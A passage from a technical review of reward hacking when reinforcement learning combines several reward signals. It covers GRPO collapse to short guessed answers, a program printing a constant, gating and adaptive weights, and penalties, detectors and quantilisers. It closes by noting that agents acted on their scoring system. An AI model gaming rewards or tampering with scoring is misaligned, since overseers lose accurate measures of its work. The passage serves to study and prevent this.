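Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy trained with GRPO ends up always choosing the auxiliary action, even if it strongly favours the primary one at the start. In one calculation, the policy initially chose the primary action 45 per cent of the time and the auxiliary action 5 per cent. The primary action became more common at first, but the auxiliary action eventually replaced it. If the true objective weights the signals at 0.9 and 0.1, its value falls to 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a policy that always chooses the primary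 action.

The theorem describes the average update and does not account for random variation between batches. It also describes the eventual result of training, which may take far more updates than a real run. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$, training from one starting point took a million updates for the auxiliary action to reach 99 per cent. The proof covers Dr. GRPO but not MO-GRPO, which standardises each signal separately and kept the primary action in some of the calculations.

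Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. A sum with equal weights rates a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one. Designers who really held that view would have no complaint about the result. If the true objective is a weighted sum with a larger weight $w_P$ on the primary signal and $w_A$ on the auxiliary one, the policy that training selects is worse than the alternative exactly when

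$$\rho\,w_P > w_A$$

At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds for any $\rho$ above about 0.11. The equal-weight sum therefore trades the rewards against each other at a rate that few designers would accept, and the consequences become visible in training.

### Short answers to hard problems

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training language models on hard mathematics problems, with correctness as the primary signal and one of two rules as the auxiliary signal. The brevity rule rewarded any answer under 200 tokens. The other rule rewarded any negative final answer, and was deliberately flawed because only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,498 problems that it had not trained on. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

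| Training reward | pass@4 with brevity | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short | pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
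| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

With the equal-weight sum, the model stopped reasoning and wrote nine tokens, just enough for a final answer, which was usually a guess. Every answer was short, but only about a fifth were correct. With the negative-answer rule, almost all its answers were negative.

The brevity result improved on the untrained model, from 0.076 to 0.220, but training on correctness alone did better still. A designer who compared the brevity result only with the untrained model would have missed this. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512, so it probably ran out of room on many problems.

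The minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short. The model still settled on guessing, even though wrong guesses got no reward. Before training, only 0.3 per cent of its answers were both correct and short, and a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to produce more. Trust-anchored gating also rewards long correct answers, yet 33.2 per cent of the answers it produced were both correct and short, against 20.5 per cent with the minimum. This is probably because the model could learn to solve the problems first and shorten its solutions later.

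Once the model had stopped reasoning, removing the brevity reward did not bring the reasoning back. Li and colleagues tested a constraint that at least half the answers should be short, with a Lagrange multiplier as the weight on brevity. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of the model meeting the constraint, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. Training cannot reinforce successful full solutions if the policy never attempts one.

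Models trained to write programs showed the same pattern. The primary signal rewarded programs that passed all the tests, and the auxiliary signal rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, but only 0.350 when trained on the sum of the two signals, which was below the untrained model's 0.459. Training on the sum also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter version's score from 0.176 to 0.096. One of that model's programs was fast because it printed a constant without reading the input.

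### Where a smaller weight helped

Reducing the weight on the auxiliary signal worked in only one of the four combinations of model and auxiliary signal that Li and colleagues tested on mathematics. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the auxiliary one, Qwen3-4B almost ignored the negative-answer rule and scored 0.616, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.040 under the same rule. With the brevity rule, the larger model scored 0.213 and the smaller one 0.202.

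For the smaller model and the negative-answer rule, Li and colleagues also tried other auxiliary weights between 0.1 and 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but at every weight nearly all the answers ended up negative. GRPO's standardisation can explain this, because it cancels out a small weight whenever a group contains no correct attempt. Before training, only 5 to 7 per cent of the models' attempts were correct, so most groups of eight would have had none.

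In this comparison, Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, although it does not erase small ones. A small weight might have worked better with Dr. GRPO on all but the hardest problems.

### Paying for extras only after success

Trust-anchored gating, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, gives one signal priority and calls it the anchor. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and one auxiliary signal $R_A$, the reward is

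$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda>0$$

In the experiments $\lambda$ was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gate on success described among the combination rules. A short wrong answer gets the lowest reward, so its advantage is never positive, however GRPO rescales the group. Li and colleagues prove that in their model this reward leads to the primary action from any starting point if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

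The gate removed most of the damage. With the gated reward for brevity, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.581, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone. With the gated reward for fast programs, it scored 0.595, slightly above the run trained on correctness alone, and its programs were somewhat faster. On one problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter version used a single pass through the data, while the same-sized model trained on correctness alone used a slow nested loop.

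Even with the gate, adding the brevity rule lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.3 per cent, with correctness alone, to 43.8 per cent. A model cannot predict whether its answer will be right, so it cannot limit short answers to the cases where it is right. After gated training, 39 per cent of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, although such answers never received any reward. Changing $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4 made little difference to that model's accuracy.

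The collapse also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 128 tokens, the equal-weight sum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because the model learned to reason within the limit. Gating scored 0.627, which was little or no better than the sum, and both were well below the 0.766 from training on correctness alone. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the negative-answer rule, the sum matched training on correctness alone for most of the run before accuracy collapsed to 0.044, so stopping earlier would have made the reward look safe.

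### Choosing the anchor

Gating works only if the right signal is the anchor. Li and colleagues choose it with short trial runs:

1. Start from the base policy and train a separate copy on each signal alone for 300 steps.
2. Let each trained copy answer a set of new problems.
3. Measure how far the copy has moved from the base policy.
4. Choose the signal that moved its copy the least, discard the copies and train the base policy on the gated reward.

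If $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on signal $k$ and $\pi_0$ is the base policy, the measure is the KL divergence per token,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]}{\text{average length of the answers from }\pi_k}$$

where $x$ is a problem. The reasoning is that shortcuts tend to be behaviours the base policy almost never shows. A signal that pays for a shortcut will therefore move its copy a long way.

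The order of the two policies in the divergence formula matters. Suppose the base policy uses a shortcut once in a million answers and the trained copy uses it in 5 per cent. The divergence of the copy from the base policy is about 0.49, but with the policies swapped it is only 0.05. If the shortcut were a thousand times rarer under the base policy, the first figure would rise to about 0.84 and the second would stay at 0.05, because the swapped version averages over the base policy's answers, which almost never contain the shortcut.

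Li and colleagues compared eight combinations of model and auxiliary signal, and this method chose correctness in all of them. The copy trained on the auxiliary signal moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the one trained on correctness. With the policies swapped, the method would have chosen brevity for Qwen3-4B.

However, a small movement does not show that a signal matters. If a model already passes a formatting check on almost every attempt, training on that check will hardly change it. The method could then choose formatting as the anchor and reward correct answers only if they are well formatted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. In their experiments, the designers already knew that correctness was the primary signal and could have named it without trial runs.

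The method also requires a single primary signal, and Li and colleagues leave cases with several or none to future work. In the epidemic example, neither health nor income should be primary if a government wants to balance the two. Gating income on health would treat a policy that misses the health threshold as worthless whatever it did for incomes, and gating health on income would do the reverse.

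### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse with milder auxiliary signals. They trained language models on mathematics with equally weighted signals for accuracy, adherence to a required format, and length. The length signal was lenient, giving full reward up to 2,800 tokens and falling to zero at the 3,000-token limit.

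Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the reward, for format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The model was learning to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three available points.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a sum assigns the same reward to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format, so training cannot distinguish them. The second is that the easier signals improve first, and correct answers then become too rare in each group for the agent to learn much from them.

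The format and length signals also overlapped. An answer that hit the token limit lost its length reward and usually failed the format check too, because the model never wrote the closing tag. The model therefore lost up to 2 points for not finishing and 1 for being wrong. In an invented example, a quick guess always finishes and is right 5 per cent of the time, so it earns 2.05 points on average. A careful solution finishes with probability $q$ and is then right 90 per cent of the time, but earns nothing if it doesn't finish. It earns $2.9q$ on average, so it beats guessing only if $q$ is above 71 per cent. If accuracy were the only signal, it would beat guessing whenever $q$ was above 6 per cent. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets of test problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B model's length score was only 26 out of 100, so most of its answers were too long.

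In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 55.9 per cent before training. After training on the same equally weighted signals, it fell to 37.5 per cent with GRPO, 52.5 per cent with GDPO and 54.3 per cent with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value network. The algorithm clearly made a difference, but Yuan and colleagues did not report a run trained on accuracy alone, so their results do not show how much of the drop came from the extra signals.

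### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each signal $i$, the program keeps a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. It then calculates three factors:

$$S_i = \operatorname{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

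Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\operatorname{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is always positive and grows with $x$. The constants $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly each factor responds. $S_i$ is large when a signal lags behind the others, $V_i$ when it is unstable, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. With $K$ signals, the weights are

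$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

Suppose three yes/no signals have steady means of 0.10 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. With the default settings for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.07 each. Being correct then adds about 43 times as much to the reward as being well formatted, which removes the incentive to give quick wrong answers.

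The table gives average scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Higher for signals that are improving fastest | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

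AMRP had the highest accuracy, but its mean score was lower than that of the fixed weights. The mean gives a point of formatting the same weight as a point of accuracy, which is the weighting that caused the collapse, so it is a poor measure of the result if accuracy matters most. Someone who needed every answer to finish within the limit might still prefer the version that gave more weight to fast-improving signals.

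Training raised accuracy by 4.8 points, but the gain depended on the settings. When Yuan and colleagues varied each setting in turn, accuracy ranged from 54.45, which was below the untrained model's accuracy, to 60.72 with the default settings. These were single training runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

AMRP did better in training models to answer questions with citations. For Llama 3.1 8B, average correctness was 37.4 with equal weights and 65.7 with AMRP, and citation quality rose from 81.0 to 85.4. But citations can hide a failure. In one case, the source named Rob Davies, the correct answer, but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave his name.

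The AMRP formula gives more weight to signals that lag behind, regardless of their importance. In mathematics, it gives more weight to accuracy for this reason. If an unimportant signal lagged because the policy could not improve it, that signal would get the extra weight instead. Designers can build a fixed preference into the weights, but when Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the priority of each of the other signals, average accuracy was 60.19, slightly below the 60.72 they had reached without that preference.

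### A gate in a medical search agent

A fixed gate is simpler when the primary signal is obvious. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, used one to train a 30-billion-parameter language model that searches the web to answer medical questions. They warn that an agent with a separate reward for formatting tends to force out an answer before it runs out of room, even a wrong one, to collect that reward. Their rule pays

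$$R=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{if the answer is correct and well formatted}\\ 0.8 & \text{if it is correct but badly formatted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As with trust-anchored gating, the extra signal has no influence in a group without a correct answer. If all eight attempts are correct and half are well formatted, the well-formatted ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training therefore pushes strongly for good formatting, but only where the answers are already right.

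The finished agent scored 55.7 per cent on a set of 140 expert-checked questions, compared with 40.7 per cent for the model it started from. Lin and colleagues had also added new training data and a stage of imitation learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate. The gate removes the reward for well-formatted wrong answers, but an agent could still earn reward by fooling whatever judges correctness.

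### When an extra signal helps

These results conflict with a broad version of the claim by Yu and colleagues, based on Sotopia-RL, that using more signals reduces reward hacking. Li and colleagues added signals to Qwen3-4B's correctness reward one at a time and then together, with equal weights, and measured accuracy across single attempts:

| Signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 50.3% |
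| Correctness and brevity | 20.7% |
| Correctness and negative answers | 3.4% |
| All three | 1.8% |

Each new signal gave the model another way to earn reward without solving the problem. Accuracy with all three signals was 45.2 per cent when the reward was gated.

An extra signal can help if it stops a known exploit from raising the total reward. Adding journey time to the traffic proxy, with enough weight, would penalise the car for waiting on the slip road. Adding political cost to the epidemic proxy would include the factor that Pan and colleagues thought was missing. Signals that rise together are also less likely to conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained models on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated, and equal fixed weights worked almost as well as AMRP (78.9 against 79.5 for Qwen3-4B). However, one learned reward model supplied all three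 scores and also judged the results, so the comparison could not reveal an error that the three scores shared.

Practical experience with combined rewards is also mixed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends gating on correctness when a policy exploits a combined reward, but it describes a case in which training on a single answer-matching score collapsed and training on several rewards did not. One practitioner's runs are weak evidence, but they fit the view that what the signals measure matters more than how many there are.

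Li, Yuan, Lin and their colleagues trained language models on mathematics, code, search and question answering, not in physical or social simulators. Their experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about Sotopia-RL, where a good relationship may help a character reach its goal, whereas a nine-token answer cannot help solve a problem. Their theorem also covers just one decision with yes/no signals, while a walking robot makes thousands of decisions and receives signals that vary continuously. Pan and colleagues trained their policies with algorithms other than GRPO, so the loss of small weights within a group cannot explain their results. The underlying incentive can still arise in a simulator, because a robot reliably avoids most penalties by standing still but risks a fall by trying to walk.

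## Noticing and limiting over-optimisation

A separate plot of accuracy would have shown that Yuan and colleagues' model was learning to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Other failures do not appear in any rewarded signal. If the reward measures only average speed, a car that waits on a slip road for ever looks like a success. Designers therefore need some measurements that training never uses, and ways to limit how far a policy can go wrong before those measurements reveal the problem.

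### What to record

1. Plot every signal separately, in its own units and before any rescaling. A running z-score stays close to zero even while the raw signal steadily gets worse. Plot the worst tenth of episodes as well as the average.

2. Keep at least one measure of the outcome out of the reward, and calculate it at regular intervals on a fixed set of test episodes. For the drones, this could be the share of test calls that connect.

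3. Watch for one signal levelling off near its maximum while another falls. An easy signal that has reached its maximum has no more reward to offer, so training should turn to the harder ones. If a harder signal keeps falling, the policy has probably settled on a shortcut, and more training is unlikely to help.

4. Save a copy of the policy often and watch its highest-scoring episodes, because that is where exploits collect. Behaviour can change suddenly, so a copy from every few thousand steps is more useful than one from the end of each day.

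5. Test the policy in a second simulator and, where it is safe, on the real system.

Designers need to measure the outcome over enough episodes to detect a real change. If the success rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, they need about 780 test episodes at each measurement for the fall to equal two standard errors. Using the same starting conditions each time usually reduces that number.

A second simulator is most informative when the designers also run the base policy in it. Suppose the base policy scores 10 in the first simulator and 8 in the second, and the trained policy scores 20 and 9. Training added 10 points in the first simulator but only 1 in the second, so most of the gain probably depends on quirks of the first. If the policy gains about as much in both but the unrewarded outcome gets worse, the fault more likely lies in the signals or the way they are combined. Two simulators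 can share an error, which only a real trial would reveal.

### A speed score that rewarded stalling

Checks of this kind exposed a misleading result in a traffic simulator. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a model on recorded traffic to generate the movements of simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. Engineers can steer these road users towards a higher score for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. Steering the model hard towards a score can exploit the score in much the same way as reinforcement learning can, although the model was not trained by reinforcement learning.

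The speed score is a penalty on movement, so slower driving scores higher and a stationary car scores best of all. The researchers wanted slower driving that still looked realistic. They compared an early version of the model with the final one:

| When steered towards a higher speed score | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the speed score | 51.3 | 8.15 |
| Road users slower than about 1 metre per second | 75.9% | 65.1% |
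| Average speed, as a share of the recorded speed | 61% | 94.7% |
| Road users off the road after eight seconds | 34.6% | 32.5% |

The early version's score responded six times as strongly to steering as the final version's, but the other measurements show that this was largely because steering brought traffic to a halt. The share of stalled road users means little without a baseline, since about 63 per cent of road users in the final version were already that slow without steering.

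The checks don't show exactly where over-optimisation begins either. When Lu and colleagues steered the final version five times as hard, the gain in the speed score rose to 14.1, and average speed fell to 89.1 per cent of the recorded speed. Someone has to decide how much slowing is acceptable, preferably before seeing the scores.

Their score for staying on the road shows why an outcome measure needs to be defined separately from the score used to steer the model. The steering score subtracts the average score of road users on the same map, and it rose by 0.61. On the plain penalty for leaving the road, the same model did slightly worse than without steering (−0.12), and its distance from the centre of the lane hardly changed. A test that reused the steering score would have shown only the improvement.

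### Detecting bad policies automatically

People can't watch every episode, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out bad policies without knowing the true reward. They used 74 policies trained on five of their flawed traffic and epidemic rewards. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out unclear cases.

Each detector starts from a trusted policy, a fairly small network that people have checked and found acceptable. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current situation. It treats the unknown policy as more suspicious when the differences are larger. The detectors use two measures of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and take either the average or the range over the run.

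The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Flawed reward | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
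| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one reward, and nobody would know in advance which detector to trust for a new reward. Both averages did little better than guessing on the reward that produced the stopped car, a failure that would be obvious to anyone watching. This is possibly because the detectors compare actions only in situations that the unknown policy has already reached, and do not measure whether the trusted policy would have reached them.

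The samples were also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, giving 21 pairs, so reordering one pair would move the score by nearly 5 points. Better detectors are possible, but Pan and colleagues warn that if designers put a detector into the training objective, the policy will learn to exploit it as well. It is therefore safer to use a detector to alert people than to add it to the reward as another penalty.

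### A proxy that is good only near familiar behaviour

The comparison with a trusted policy can also limit over-optimisation directly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times.

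The formal version uses the occupancy measure, written here as $\mu$, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, with averages $m$ and $\tilde m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ under the base policy. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

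Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It still covers proxies that are wildly wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation between average speed and journey time gave no information about that strategy.

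The base policy is sometimes a low bar. Li and colleagues' model learned to guess instead of reasoning but still beat the untrained model, so under this definition it was not reward hacking. The definition identifies policies that are worse than no training, and designers who want to find the peak need another test.

### Why similar actions can lead somewhere else

The usual way to keep a language model near its base policy is to penalise the KL divergence between the trained and base policies' choices of action. This can fail when small changes accumulate. For example, if a base policy steps left or right with equal probability and a trained policy steps left 51 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.0002 per step. After 10,000 steps, however, the trained policy is on average 200 steps further left, twice the standard deviation of the base policy's position.

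Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in the glucose simulator. A policy that stayed close to the base policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin at each decision, let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range. Comparing the policies' occupancy measures reveals this because those measures record the states the patient reaches.

They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

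$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1$$

which grows much faster when a policy does something that was rare before. For the one-in-a-billion bug in Kwa and colleagues' example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was only 0.013, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

### A bound on the true gain

Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the gain in proxy return over the base policy and $\Delta$ the gain in true return, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

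$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A policy at a given chi-squared divergence can raise the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain. The rest must come from the true reward, and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

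With $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if $\chi^2=1$. If $\chi^2=4$, the bound is −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer rules out a loss. The policy may still be safe when the bound is negative, but the correlation isn't enough to establish that. If the policy does anything that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no bound.

Training maximises the proxy return minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. From its output $d(s,a)$ they estimate how many times as often the trained policy takes an action in a state as the base policy does, and they adjust the reward:

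$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

An action that has become 100 times as common gets 100 times the penalty of one whose frequency has not changed. The program trains the discriminator and the policy in turn.

### Results in traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of the simulators Pan and colleagues had used. They reversed the glucose rewards, so that the patient's health became the true reward and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

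| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

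Every penalty prevented the worst damage. In the glucose simulator, penalties on actions left the patient no better off than the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the traffic simulation, it achieved 84 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the KL penalty on actions. Most of the advantage in the glucose simulator came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered far less.

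The epidemic result shows that staying close to the base policy can limit improvement. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved only 11 per cent of the possible improvement. A variant that compared only the states, using KL divergence, reached −10.24, or 21 per cent. If the best strategy is very different from the base policy, any penalty of this kind will tend to keep the policy away from it.

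These results are also for the best penalty size that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, judged by the true reward, which designers usually cannot measure so freely. But the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of sizes than the penalties on actions, so a rough guess at the size may be good enough.

The formula for $\lambda$ requires the correlation and the proxy's standard deviation, and estimates of both from a sample can be misleading. A million episodes from the base policy would almost certainly not include the one-in-a-billion bug. If the proxy's standard deviation in that sample were 1, the penalty for exploiting the bug would be at most about 32 points, while the gain would be about 1,000. This would not contradict the theorem, because the designers would have used incorrect estimates in the formula.

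### Training against the least favourable reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak. Their method considers every possible true reward with correlation $r$ and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. This leads to a tighter bound:

$$\Delta\;\ge\; r\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2)}$$

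The subtraction of $\tilde\Delta^2$ allows for movement that the proxy gain itself requires, since no policy can gain 1 standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence below 1. For $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1:

| $\chi^2$ | Earlier bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new bound gives a better estimate of how much a safe policy gains, which can lead training to a different policy. It does not prove any additional policy safe, because both bounds reach zero at $\chi^2=\tilde\Delta^2/(1-r^2)$.

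Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves higher worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. This is unsurprising, because their method optimises the worst case. They also report higher average returns and less variation across a large range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that the method helps.

One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known signals with unknown weights, which fits the combined rewards designers commonly write. The program then outputs the weights under which the current policy would do worst. If nearly all the weight is on hospital admissions, for example, the designers know to examine that signal first.

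### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no change to the reward. The designers regularly measure the outcome that the reward leaves out, stop training when it has fallen several times in a row, and go back to the best saved copy of the agent. This suits the common pattern in which the true objective rises and then falls, as it did when Pan and colleagues trained for longer on their Riverraid proxy.

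Choosing the best saved copy of an agent requires a reliable outcome measure, and the choice favours copies whose measured scores are too high by chance. Suppose 20 saved copies all have a true success rate of 60 per cent and the designers test each on a separate set of 780 episodes. The copy with the highest score will appear about 3 percentage points better than it is. Testing the chosen copy again on new episodes removes this bias.

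Stopping training early can fail in two ways. If a collapse comes late, as it did for Li and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, designers who stop before it may reuse the flawed reward for the next model. An early copy is also not automatically safer. Lu and colleagues' early version stalled traffic more than the final one, which had trained five times as long, although other differences between the versions may explain the improvement. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs no outcome measure but gives up a substantial share of the reward.

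### Ensembles of reward models

When a network supplies a reward signal, designers can train several versions of it and be cautious where the versions disagree, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If three reward models score one answer 6, 6 and 6 and another 9, 9 and 3, the second answer ranks higher by average but the first ranks higher by lowest score.

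Coste and colleagues tested both methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model in place of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues had done. Both methods reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. They did better when the members had gone through separate pretraining, the expensive first stage of training on general text, than when the members differed only in the later stage.

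An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single one. It also does not protect against a flawed formula, because five copies of a program that calculates average speed will all return the same value in the case of the car on the slip road.

### Limits on each signal

Designers can also stop rewarding a signal once it has reached a useful level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues did this for language models trained on several reward models at once. For each signal, they looked for the point beyond which a higher score no longer meant better text. They then used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the signals' weights during training so that no signal went past that point.

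They found that the limits depend on how the signals are correlated, so a designer who finds each limit by training on one signal alone may set it in the wrong place for the combined reward. Finding the limits also requires some measurement of true quality. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general replace the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing constraints and weights.

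Timing also matters, because a limit works best if it takes effect before the policy loses the behaviour the designers want to keep. Li and colleagues' brevity constraint removed the reward for short answers only after the model had stopped reasoning. Gates and adaptive weights are meant to prevent such losses from the start.

### Quantilisers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks the actions a base policy might take by their proxy scores. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, it picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the base policy takes each action. With $q=0.01$, it picks from the top-scoring 1 per cent.

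No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If the base policy causes an average harm of $C$, with harm never below zero, the quantiliser's average harm is at most

$$\frac{C}{q}$$

Suppose a base trading policy hits a destructive bug once in 10,000 decisions and the bug earns the highest score. A maximiser would choose it every time, while a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ would choose it 1 per cent of the time. The bound holds whatever the true objective is and requires no estimate of $r$. The quantiliser's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is at most $1/q-1$, or 99 here.

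The protection weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. A policy that picks from the top half at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. Ranking whole episodes avoids this, but requires generating about 100 episodes to choose from the top 1 per cent. A quantiliser also can't find a strategy that the base policy never tries, and it can still cause any harm that the base policy causes often. If one decision in 100 is a high-scoring mistake, picking from the top 1 per cent could select only that mistake.

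### First responses to common symptoms

All these methods assume that the score comes from the intended program. But agents may also act on the scoring system, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in the Hugging Face incident.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
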